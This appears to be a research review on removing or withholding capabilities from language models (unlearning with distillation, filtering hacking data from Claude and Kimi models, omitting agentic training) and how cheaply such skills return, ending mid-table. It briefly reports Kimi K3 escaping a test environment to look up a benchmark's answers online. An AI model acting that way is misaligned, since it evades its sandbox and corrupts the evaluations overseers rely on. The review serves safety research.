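A low score can mean that a model has lost a skill or that it has stopped showing it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* makes the most careful attempt to tell these apart for a skill. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and arithmetic, including equations and word problems. They also trained a comparison model whose training data included addition and subtraction but no multiplication or division.

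The researchers took the model that could do all four operations and trained it to copy the comparison model's outputs, until the two behaved almost identically on every kind of question. Then they gave both models the same training in multiplication and division. The copying model learned much faster, because its weights had kept something useful that no test of its answers would have revealed. The same happened with Korean in a bilingual model.

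This is a serious problem for the other results in the table. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't test how quickly their pruned models could relearn programming because retraining was too expensive, and Xie and colleagues report no such test either. Both teams changed their models' weights, but nobody knows how much programming ability remained.

The researchers found a way to make deletion last longer. They first used ordinary unlearning, training the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens when given a multiplication or division problem, and to answer addition and subtraction problems as before. This took only ten training steps and produced the scores in the table. They then used distillation, training a new network with random initial weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learned only from those outputs, so it had no access to any skill that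 remained in the old model but didn't appear in them. When the researchers tried to teach the new network multiplication and division, it learned far more slowly than the unlearned model had, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

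A larger α destroys more of the old network, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then restores the abilities that the unlearned model still showed. At the strongest settings, the distilled model resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It took heavier damage to noticeably slow the relearning of arithmetic than of Korean.

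Unlearning followed by distillation probably offers the strongest technical case for deleting a skill. Its best feature for a developer worried about skills is that it needs few labels, because skills are hard to trace to particular documents. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, enough to show the model what to stop doing. Many companies already distil large models into smaller and cheaper ones, so they could add the unlearning step without much extra work.

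However, if unlearning damages a useful skill, distillation passes the damage on. Scores on addition and subtraction had already fallen by eight points before distillation began. When the researchers applied the method to hazardous knowledge in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the model's score on a general exam fell by about 5%, which they attribute to using far too little data for the repair. A developer with the original training data might do better.

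Anyone can also recognise a multiplication problem, which isn't true of a task that uses agentic skill. A model that can add and reason at length can multiply by repeated addition. The small model in this experiment couldn't do this because it had to answer more or less directly, but a modern reasoning model could, or it could use a calculator.

### When one skill is built on another

Multiplication depends on addition, but a person can add without knowing how to multiply. Deleting multiplication while keeping addition should therefore be easier than the reverse. Machine learning engineering depends on programming in a similar way, so a developer has some hope of removing it while keeping programming.

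Michaud and colleagues studied this kind of dependence by training very small networks on an artificial task. Each input contained 64 binary digits and four switches, and each switch corresponded to its own group of four digits. With one switch on, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in that group was odd or even. With all four switches on, it had to do the same for the 16 digits in the four groups combined. The 16-digit problem is extremely hard to learn directly, but easy for a network that can solve the four small problems, because it only has to combine their answers.

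The researchers trained 40 networks on the 16-digit problem alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture that included the small problems, and 27 learned the 16-digit problem, typically within 200 million examples. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, probably because the first layer could solve the small problems and the second could combine the results.

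This supports the idea that a developer could keep a model from learning an advanced skill by removing the skill's prerequisites. But if the developer leaves programming and debugging in the model because customers need them, and removes only machine learning engineering, the model is like the networks that had learned the small problems, and may need little training to regain the skill.

Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is contrived and that many narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, learn well from narrow data without training on internet text first. The experiment makes it plausible that a network could quickly relearn the 16-digit problem after losing it, but they didn't test this, because they trained the networks on all the problems at once.

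Another part of their work is more favourable to removal. They trained networks on two unrelated families of these problems and tried to delete one family while keeping the other. When they only removed the neurons that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep, the two were often entangled, and a little retraining brought back part of the unwanted one. How much came back depended on the random numbers used at the start of training. They then trained the network further on the wanted family, with a penalty that encouraged it to use as few neurons as possible. In the example they describe, this deleted the unwanted family, and they could not recover it by retraining.

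So entanglement isn't always permanent, and a developer may be able to undo it with extra training. But that training has to cover everything worth keeping, because anything left out is likely to disappear along with the target skill. In the toy network, that meant a single kind of puzzle, but for a general assistant it would mean nearly all the work that customers bring, including the software projects whose skills the developer is trying to separate from machine learning.

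### What these experiments would remove from a product

The tests in these experiments were short, usually a single problem with a single answer. Short tests are much more reliable for measuring what a model lost than what it kept. A model that can't write a ten-line function is unlikely to complete a week-long software project, at least without tools that do the programming for it. But small losses on short problems add up over a long task. For example, the arithmetic model's accuracy at addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting five such problems right in a row fell from 51% to 32%.

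None of these experiments measured an agent's performance over a long task after unlearning. The 64.8% MMLU score that Li and colleagues report is good evidence that their model still knew history and law, but little evidence that it could still follow a plan for three hours.

The larger difficulty is that the experiments tried to delete programming, which is what users of a coding agent pay for. The researchers chose it as a test partly because it is broad, useful and easy to score. Deleting it would certainly make a model worse at AI research, but the developer would lose the same customers as one that had never taught its model to program. A company that sells a translation or customer-service model might accept the loss of programming skill. It could use these methods today, though it would still have to check how quickly the skill returns.

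None of these studies tried to delete machine learning engineering while keeping software engineering. The obvious way to try would be to use records of agents training models as examples of what to forget, and records of agents doing ordinary software work as examples of what to keep. Most unlearning methods lower the model's performance on the first set while maintaining it on the second, and these goals conflict where the sets share a skill. Both sets would include reading code, running tests and tracing faults, so a method that protected software engineering would tend to protect those skills too. It would mainly delete specialist facts, many of which an agent can look up.

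## Commercial models trained without hacking data

None of the deletion experiments produced a commercially viable model, but two AI companies have tried to limit hacking skills in models they sell. Anthropic did this with two Claude models in 2026, and the Chinese company Moonshot did it with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Commercial models trained without hacking data are the closest real cases to removing machine learning engineering skills. Someone who attacks software has to read unfamiliar code, guess what is wrong with it, test the guess and try again, much as an engineer does when speeding up a training script. Both kinds of work require specialist knowledge on top of ordinary programming.

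The tests in this section distinguish between finding flaws and exploiting them. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that someone could misuse. Looking for vulnerabilities is close to normal debugging, and programmers do it to make their own products safer. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, usually to run an attacker's code on someone else's computer, and most programmers never write one. Anthropic and the government testers switched off the Claude models' safeguards, so those models' scores reflect what they can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

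### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview, a stronger model whose release it limited because of cybersecurity risks. In the Opus 4.7 launch post, Anthropic says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability during training, but doesn't explain how. The method could have been filtering, omission or something else.

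Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the results from the system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with each model. On CyberGym, where a model reads a description of a known flaw in an open-source project and tries to reproduce it, Opus 4.7 scored 73%, Opus 4.6 scored 74% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. In another test, models try to write working exploits for old flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview.

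Anthropic reports that the model also made notable gains in software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks, and that users could now hand over coding work that had needed close supervision. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* adds that accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. Agentic skill improved while most of the hacking results barely moved, as one would expect if Anthropic had limited only hacking.

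The results don't show that the attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability worked, because neither the launch post nor thezvi's summary includes a comparison with a version trained without that attempt. Opus 4.6 had almost never produced a full Firefox exploit, so there was little ability to remove, and an ordinary upgrade might not have raised the score much either. Partial successes on the Firefox test rose from 22.8% to 45.2%, so some of the general improvement did carry over to hacking.

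Later models scored higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, released in May, describes the model as somewhat better at hacking than Opus 4.7 on most tests, though still far behind Mythos Preview. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 wrote full exploits in 1.2% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In July, three months after Opus 4.7's result, Opus 5 did so in 52.4%.

The comparison over time is rough because Anthropic has improved its test software between models. Opus 5's training data may also include descriptions of some of the flaws, since it runs to May 2026 and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them by then. Neither seems likely to explain a fortyfold increase.

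### Claude Opus 5

According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and any hacking skill probably comes from general improvement. Anthropic thus reports omitting deliberate cybersecurity training, but its description of the training data mentions filtering only in general terms and doesn't mention removing security material.

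The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, a stronger hacking model from Anthropic.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
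| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: simulated operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is the clearest test of finding flaws. Anthropic gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. Opus 5 found flaws in almost as many places as Mythos 5, but turned fewer than a third as many into full exploits. Those counts are so small that the difference is probably partly luck, but the Firefox results show the same pattern with larger numbers. The gap was narrower on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Opus 5 produced three quarters as many full exploits there as Mythos 5.

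One explanation is that ordinary software work gives a model plenty of practice at finding mistakes but very little at exploiting them. If so, omitting hacking tasks would limit only the specialised part of the skill, which is writing exploits. The model would still get better at finding flaws as it improved overall, because ordinary work also trains that ability.

The two models may differ for other reasons, though. Anthropic's account of Opus 5 leaves open whether Mythos 5 had special training in hacking. An early version of Opus 5 also did worse than Mythos 5 on a long project unrelated to hacking. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked. Opus 5 abandoned part of the goal in one of its two runs and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered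 nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic says the model got stuck checking its own work. Writing an exploit can also be a long project with many failed attempts, so the same weakness could explain some of the gap in hacking.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute complicate that explanation. The institute had early versions of Opus 5 attack simulated computer networks, which takes many dependent steps, and judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. In a harder simulation with basic defences, which no model has completed, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although it averaged fewer steps than Mythos 5. Opus 5 could evidently sustain a long attack. It was well behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations and recovery from errors,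 but Anthropic used only nine of that benchmark's challenges.

The simulated networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software, and have no active defenders. Success there may depend more on planning and persistence than on writing difficult exploits. If so, the results fit the idea that leaving out hacking data mainly limits specialised skill. A model with strong agentic skill can then still be dangerous to a weakly defended network, even without deliberate training for such attacks.

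### AI research skill in Opus 5

Anthropic rates Opus 5's AI R&D ability as comparable to that of Mythos 5. In one test, a model has to speed up a low-level program for graphics processors, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold improvement as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Opus 5 made the program 449 times as fast, and Mythos 5 made it 431 times as fast. In another test, the model has to speed up already optimised code for training language models. Opus 5 averaged a 14-fold improvement and Mythos 5 an eightfold one. Mythos 5 did better on two other tests, which covered compiler building and forecasting.

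Omitting deliberate training on hacking therefore didn't noticeably hold back Opus 5's machine learning engineering. The two skills can apparently develop somewhat separately, which helps a company that wants to limit only hacking. It also means a developer can't expect to restrain AI research by omitting some other dangerous subject.

Opus 5 does not show how omitting AI research itself from training would affect a model. These tests also provide little evidence about the most advanced research, since recent models exceed the best human results on all but two tasks in Anthropic's collection. Anthropic does not consider Opus 5 close to replacing its research staff and reports that AI speeds up engineering more than it improves research judgement.

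### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. By the company's own figures, K3 came close to the leading closed models at coding and office work. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability before the planned release of its weights.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wide gap between K3 and the leading models. On ExploitBench, K3 wrote full exploits for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so for 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on the simulated company network that Opus 5 later attacked. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated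 network attack* notes that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate how far behind K3 was. K3 still completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

K3 seems to be good at programming and poor at hacking, but this isn't evidence of successful removal, because the combination was fairly normal when K3 came out. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, which is also good at programming, wrote only two full exploits in 410 attempts, and the smaller Sonnet 5 wrote none. Exploit writing seems to appear later than general coding ability and then improve quickly. That is the expected pattern if an exploit needs many steps to go right, since small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task.

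The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the gap to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable 5's safeguards block requests for exploits, so a model trained on its answers could learn a lot about programming but little about exploiting flaws. If the accusation is true, K3 would be an accidental example of unlearning followed by distillation. The gap could also have a simpler cause, since the UK institute had already estimated that open models were generally four to seven months behind closed ones.

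A low exploit score also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay inside its assigned environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The launch post describes it as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work at once. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%.

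*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot limited the model's hacking ability. The model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased, which Moonshot traced to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a version trained without the filtering, on a test that requires writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The model receives the source code, the program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task. Constantin also reports scores for K3 and a rival open model from DeepSeek.

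| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

The last column is an inference. All four percentages fit a test with 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21.

The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. Allowing three attempts also hides some of the loss. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 42%. The chance of completing a job that required five such tasks, with three attempts at each, would have fallen from 61% to 35%.

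The removal may also have achieved Moonshot's aim, which according to Maier was to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with an open model. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On this test, the released version scored slightly below DeepSeek's model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. K3.1 Pro still improved at long coding tasks, so the removal evidently left enough general training to make a better agent. However, neither Maier nor Constantin gives a coding score for the unfiltered version, so we can't tell whether the removal slightly reduced coding ability.

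The removal had a small effect, though, compared with the improvement over K3. The unfiltered version scored 57 percentage points higher than K3, and removing the security data that Moonshot found reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Some of that improvement may come from material the filter missed, but much of it probably comes from better general programming and more persistence. Maier points out that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone will be able to download.

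The evidence that general training raised the score is also stronger than the evidence that removal lowered it. If the test has 21 tasks, the removal accounts for a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck. Post-training accounts for a difference of ten tasks between K3 and the released model, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Moonshot designed the test, chose the filter and reported the results, so outside testing would help verify both comparisons.

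Above all, Moonshot removed security study and practice only from the training that followed pretraining. K3.1 Pro uses the same pretrained base as K3, so it kept whatever its pretraining text had taught it about security, which was probably a lot. The weapons experiments, by contrast, removed material before the models had learned from it. A developer who also filtered security text out of pretraining might lower the score much further. Roland and colleagues did separate cybersecurity from a small model's general knowledge, but they didn't test whether the model could write an exploit.

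### From hacking to AI research

These cases are evidence about removing AI research skills only if hacking and AI research depend on ordinary programming to a similar degree. Exploit writing probably depends on it less, which would make hacking easier to remove. An exploit makes software do something its designers tried to prevent, which is rarely the goal of ordinary programming. A developer can therefore recognise many exploit-writing tasks by their goal and leave them out of the training data, and few customers need a model that can complete them.

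Machine learning engineering is more like finding flaws, because ordinary software tasks train the general skills that the fine-tuning job needs. Opus 5 was trained without hacking data and was still almost level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. A model that had never practised on machine learning tasks might likewise do most machine learning engineering well.

Customers also want a model to find flaws in code. Anthropic blocks most Opus 5 users from writing exploits with the model, but it lets all of them search source code for vulnerabilities because finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software. Debugging is also a core part of writing software, so removing it to slow down AI research would take away a skill customers need.

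Some parts of AI research may be more like exploit writing. Keeping a training run stable across thousands of processors is a specialised job that few software companies ever do, and a model without practice might be noticeably worse at it. Leaving such work out of the training data could therefore make a model worse at the most advanced AI research without affecting its routine engineering. This could matter for safety if the most advanced work limits how fast AI systems can improve one another.

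The gap might not last, however. Opus 5 wrote full Firefox exploits less often in July than Mythos Preview had in April, but far more often than any earlier Opus model. If the same is true of AI research skill, a developer who omits the most specialised research tasks from training would delay the ability by some months, and ordinary coding improvements would keep shortening that delay. A few months could still be useful if the developer had a plan for them.

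Omitting training data might work better for open-ended research than it did for hacking. Exploit tests give a clear result within hours, so an agent can learn from its failures by trying again. This is much harder in open-ended research, so a model that had never practised it would have fewer chances to teach itself during use. General coding skill might also make up for less of the missing practice than it did in hacking. None of the tests on Claude or Kimi covers open-ended research.

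## How agentic skill is added, and how cheaply it can be put back

A developer could leave out all the training that turns a model into a good agent, a much broader omission than Anthropic and Moonshot made with hacking. The developer would only pretrain on ordinary text and teach the model to follow instructions and answer questions. This is probably the strongest proposal for a less agentic model. The developer doesn't have to find the pretraining documents that teach planning or delete anything from the model, so programming and mathematics don't suffer the damage that unlearning causes. It also saves money. Whether it would work depends on how much of an agent's skill comes from the omitted training and how easily someone else could supply that training later.

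### What the developer would leave out

Multi-step reasoning, long-term planning and tool use are rare in natural text, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on a predecessor of K3, so Moonshot generated its own examples. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 more for areas such as financial trading and robot control. It created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with written criteria for success. Language models played the users, while a simulator answered the tool calls, tracked what each call had changed, and sometimes returned a failure. Another model judged records of the agents' attempts against the criteria, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones. For programming tasks, the agents ran real code. Moonshot then trained K2 to imitate the successful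 records.

Moonshot then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The company turned bug reports and proposed code changes from GitHub into tasks that a computer could score by running tests, and built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated working environments at once. Training favoured attempts that scored above the model's average for the same task. The finished model fixed 65.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

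*KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer process at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Mid-training used about 20 billion tokens of code changes and discussions from GitHub, along with worked reasoning and simulated records of agents planning, acting and reading the results. Supervised fine-tuning used more than a million examples covering over 20 programming languages and ten areas of software work, including machine learning. Some examples came from commercial coding tools such as Claude Code. Failed tool calls stayed in the examples as context, but the model was not trained to reproduce them. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed. The first compared the model's attempts with reference solutions, and the second trained it on agentic tasks, with extra weight on those it usually failed. KAT-Coder scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly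 above Claude 4 Sonnet's 72.7%.

Zhan and colleagues report no scores for the separate stages, so it isn't clear how much a developer would lose by skipping one. They describe agentic capability as a composite of tool use, instruction following, long-context reasoning, code generation and extended dialogue, and attribute it to the combination of stages. A developer would also have to decide where agentic training begins. A developer who omitted it only from post-training would still be training the model on the simulated agent records in mid-training. Omitting the 20 billion tokens of GitHub history as well would make the model a worse programmer.

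### How much a little training adds

Three studies report scores before and after fairly small amounts of agentic training. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to teach general agentic skill to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few well-chosen examples work better than thousands of ordinary ones. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cheap way to train coding agents. All three used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

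| Study | Starting model | Agent records added | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 70 billion parameters | 1,866 | Six unfamiliar kinds of agent task | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Xiao and colleagues | GLM-4.5, 355 billion | 78 | AgencyBench | 45.1% | 73.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion | 78 | AgencyBench | 17.0% | 34.3% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Thousands | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 49.5% |

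The first row uses a scale on which 1 is the average of the models compared. GPT-3.5 scored 1.49 and GPT-4 scored 2.13.

Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on records of tasks such as online shopping, database queries and household chores in a text-based game, mixed with a larger amount of ordinary chat. Most of the task records came from GPT-4. Before the training, Llama 2 often made elementary mistakes, such as repeating an action or giving an invalid command. Afterwards, the largest model's success rate in the household game rose from 6% to 86%, while its general abilities stayed about the same. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 already had agentic ability and that the training activated it. If they are right, omitting such training leaves much of the ability unused in the weights.

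Another of their results is a stronger argument against leaving agent records out of training. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, models trained on ordinary chat alone did about as well on the unfamiliar agent tasks as models also trained on agent records. At 70 billion, chat alone produced about half of the gain. A developer can hardly leave out chat training, because it teaches an assistant to follow instructions, and it also makes the assistant a better agent. The agents were poor by current standards, though, and even the largest completed under 4% of tasks on realistic websites.

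The result from Xiao and colleagues is more striking but less informative. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research tasks until each task succeeded. The records of this work averaged 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total. Training on them raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench by 28 points, while training on 10,000 examples from an existing coding dataset raised it by less than three. But GLM-4.5 was already an agentic model, and the students had collected the records in the same command-line tool used for the test. On seven other benchmarks without that tool, the average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. The training and test material may also overlap, because the paper's example of a user request, for a board game built in stages, closely matches one of AgencyBench's ten tasks. The study shows that a few examples can adapt an existing agent to a particular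 harness and type of work, but it provides little evidence that 78 examples could turn a model without agentic training into an agent.

Shen and colleagues come closer to measuring what restoration would take. They asked a stronger model to make a vaguely described improvement to a software project, starting from a randomly chosen function. The model then described its change and tried to reproduce it from the description alone. Records of both sessions could serve as training data for a weaker model. Checking whether the reproduction matched the original change made little difference. In tests with up to 7,400 examples, the weaker model learned as much from sessions that reproduced none of the change as from sessions that reproduced all of it. They suggest that even a failed session shows how to turn an intention into an edit.

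Removing the need for tests made the data cheap. Shen and colleagues put the cost of beating earlier fully open coding agents at about $2,000, including data generation, and the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight model that scored 50.0%, at $9,000. The choice of data still matters a great deal, since another synthetic dataset raised the same Qwen model from 24.4% to only 25.6%. But Shen and colleagues have published more than 200,000 of their records, which anyone repeating the work could start with.

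Qwen 3 already handled tool calls well, which is partly why the researchers chose it. None of the three studies started with a model whose developer had deliberately withheld agentic training, and restoring the skill to such a model might cost more. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, the model without tool-use data ended up well behind Qwen after the same agentic training, so omitting such data from the earlier training stages too may be harder to reverse.

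### What software can do without further training

A better harness alone can raise a model's scores. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 60.6% with its full history and 74.9% when the harness discarded old tool results to make room for new ones. The same kind of change raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 37.0% to 57.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tools raised K2.5's score from 30.1% to 50.2%.

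These gains are as large as many from training, but both models already had extensive agentic training, so they could use what the software provided. Moonshot also built a harness in which K2.5 divides a job among several copies of itself. This raised the model's BrowseComp score to 78.4%, but Moonshot had first used reinforcement learning to train it to coordinate the copies.

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same household game as Zeng and colleagues, without extra training for the task. Their simplest harness described each tool in one line. A second also listed the valid tools at every step, and a third added detailed instructions and a reminder of what the agent was carrying. Models succeeded more often with the more informative harnesses, and the more capable models gained the most. Omitting agentic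 training may therefore limit models less as their general ability improves, because stronger models can make better use of a harness's help.

The household game overstates how much the software helps, however, because the simulator knows which actions are possible, and nobody can give an agent a similar list for an unfamiliar software project. Kim and colleagues also found that adding an informative harness after training worked less well than using it throughout training. In programming, the gain from software can be small. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that guiding a 4-billion-parameter coding agent's choice of actions as it worked raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 38.9% to 40.7%.

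### What large training runs add

The argument for omission is stronger for the most capable agents. Shen and colleagues point out that a student model can rarely do much better than the teacher it imitates. Their best teacher scored 60.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and the student closed about 70% of the initial gap. The world's best agent has no better model to imitate, so reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve it further.

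Reinforcement learning also seems to teach models things they couldn't do before. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared several models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with and without this training, on tasks that included a grid game, programming and work in a terminal. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts at each task grew. If the training only made models more consistent, the others would have caught up. Someone whose model lacks this training therefore can't fully make up for it by giving the model more attempts.

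K2.5 is evidence about a narrower omission, where a developer trains agents but leaves out one type of work. Moonshot's supervised examples contained no images, yet they taught the model to use tools on images by writing code that measured and counted things. The model still sometimes ignored the image. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks corrected this, and scores kept rising as Moonshot used more compute for it. If machine learning engineering follows the same pattern, a model trained on every other kind of software task could do it from the start, but unreliably, which would be a real limitation on long tasks.

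The computation needed for this last part of the skill depends on the scale. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs for a 9-billion-parameter coding agent that took 168 to 401 processor-hours, or about one to two days on the eight graphics processors the researchers used. Supervised training can do better than small reinforcement learning runs. Two other projects applied reinforcement learning to the same Qwen model that Shen and colleagues used and reached 39.4% and 42.2%, both below the 49.5% achieved with supervised training.

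Leading developers use far more computing power and engineering work than the SERA recipe requires. The $2,000 version of that recipe took 40 processor-days, while post-training Olmo 3, which was not a frontier model, took up to 9,200. Moonshot also needs engineers to build and maintain the 10,000 environments it runs simultaneously. K3.1 Pro's exploit scores rose sharply after much more post-training on the same base model, which suggests that training on a larger scale can add considerable skill. Omitting agentic training could therefore withhold a level of skill that only a few well-funded organisations could develop for themselves.

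That protection weakens if one of those organisations releases its agent, because others can then train on the agent's records. A model trained this way wouldn't fully match the agent, but it could skip most of the trial and error. Omission would be most effective at limiting skill if every leading developer practised it.

### A loose comparison with biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, training on 300 million tokens of biology papers did not fully restore the knowledge that filtering had removed. Xiao and colleagues improved GLM-4.5's agentic skill with 78 examples, which contain about a ninetieth as much text. This gap probably overstates how much easier agentic skill is to restore, because GLM-4.5 was already an agent, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models had to learn biology that was new to them. GLM-4.5 also has about 50 times as many parameters, and larger models usually learn more from each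 example. The standards of success differ too, since *Deep Ignorance* compares its models with an unfiltered twin, while Xiao and colleagues compared their model with its own earlier score.

The SERA experiments do not show that agentic skill takes less text or computing to restore than biology. In one, Shen and colleagues specialised a model in a single large software project with 8,000 records of up to about 32,000 tokens each, or as many as 260 million tokens in total. That is close to the amount in the biology experiment. The $2,000 recipe took 40 processor-days, compared with a day and a half for each biology attack, although the coding model was nearly five times as large.

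Biology knowledge and agentic skill differ more clearly in how easy it is to get the training material. Restoring biology knowledge takes specialist papers that an attacker may not have. Agent records can be made with any capable model and any public software project, and they don't have to be correct. Later training can also build on what the model has already read about programming and debugging.

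### Who could put the skill back

Anyone with enough hardware can train an open-weight model further, but most people don't have enough for the largest models. When Moonshot trained K2, the weights and the numbers used to update them alone took up about 6 terabytes of processor memory, spread over 256 processors. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2 (Kimi, 2026). Methods that adjust only a small share of the weights need less memory, and a small company could train the 32-billion-parameter model that Shen and colleagues used.

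Few people would need to restore agentic skill to a model, because they can download one that already has it. Kimi K3's model card advertises long engineering sessions with minimal human oversight. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer) gives Moonshot's reported score for K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as 88.3%, against 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes another open model that approaches closed ones on agentic tasks, though it is still well behind them in advanced scientific reasoning. If one open-weight developer omitted agentic training, its users could switch to one of these models.

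Leaving agentic skill out of a model protects better when the developer keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers can still get gains from building a better harness, but they can't get those from reinforcement learning unless the developer sells training as a service.

The developer faces no such barrier. It has the weights, working environments and staff to run the omitted training on an internal copy whenever it chooses. This matters for AI R&D because the feared loop of AI systems improving AI systems could start inside the company, where leaving out the training would restrain the model only as long as the company kept to that decision.

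## What removal would cost, and what developers do instead

A developer could leave agentic training out of the models it sells and keep a fully trained copy for its own staff. The lost revenue would depend on how many customers use those models as agents and how much they pay.

### What people use the models for

Coding is the most common use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. For its March Economic Index report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations from a week in February to the occupations that normally do such work. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in the Claude.ai app. Since August 2025, their share had fallen by 18% in the app but risen by 14% in the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. A large part of the API traffic came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

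According to Anthropic's June report (2026), most people had used Claude by talking to it a year earlier, but sessions now increasingly consist of long agentic tasks. People in computer and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of respondents to the company's survey, compared with 4% of US workers.

The figures vary widely with the product and with what the researchers counted.

| Product | What the study counted | Share |
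|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations about computer and mathematical tasks | 35% |
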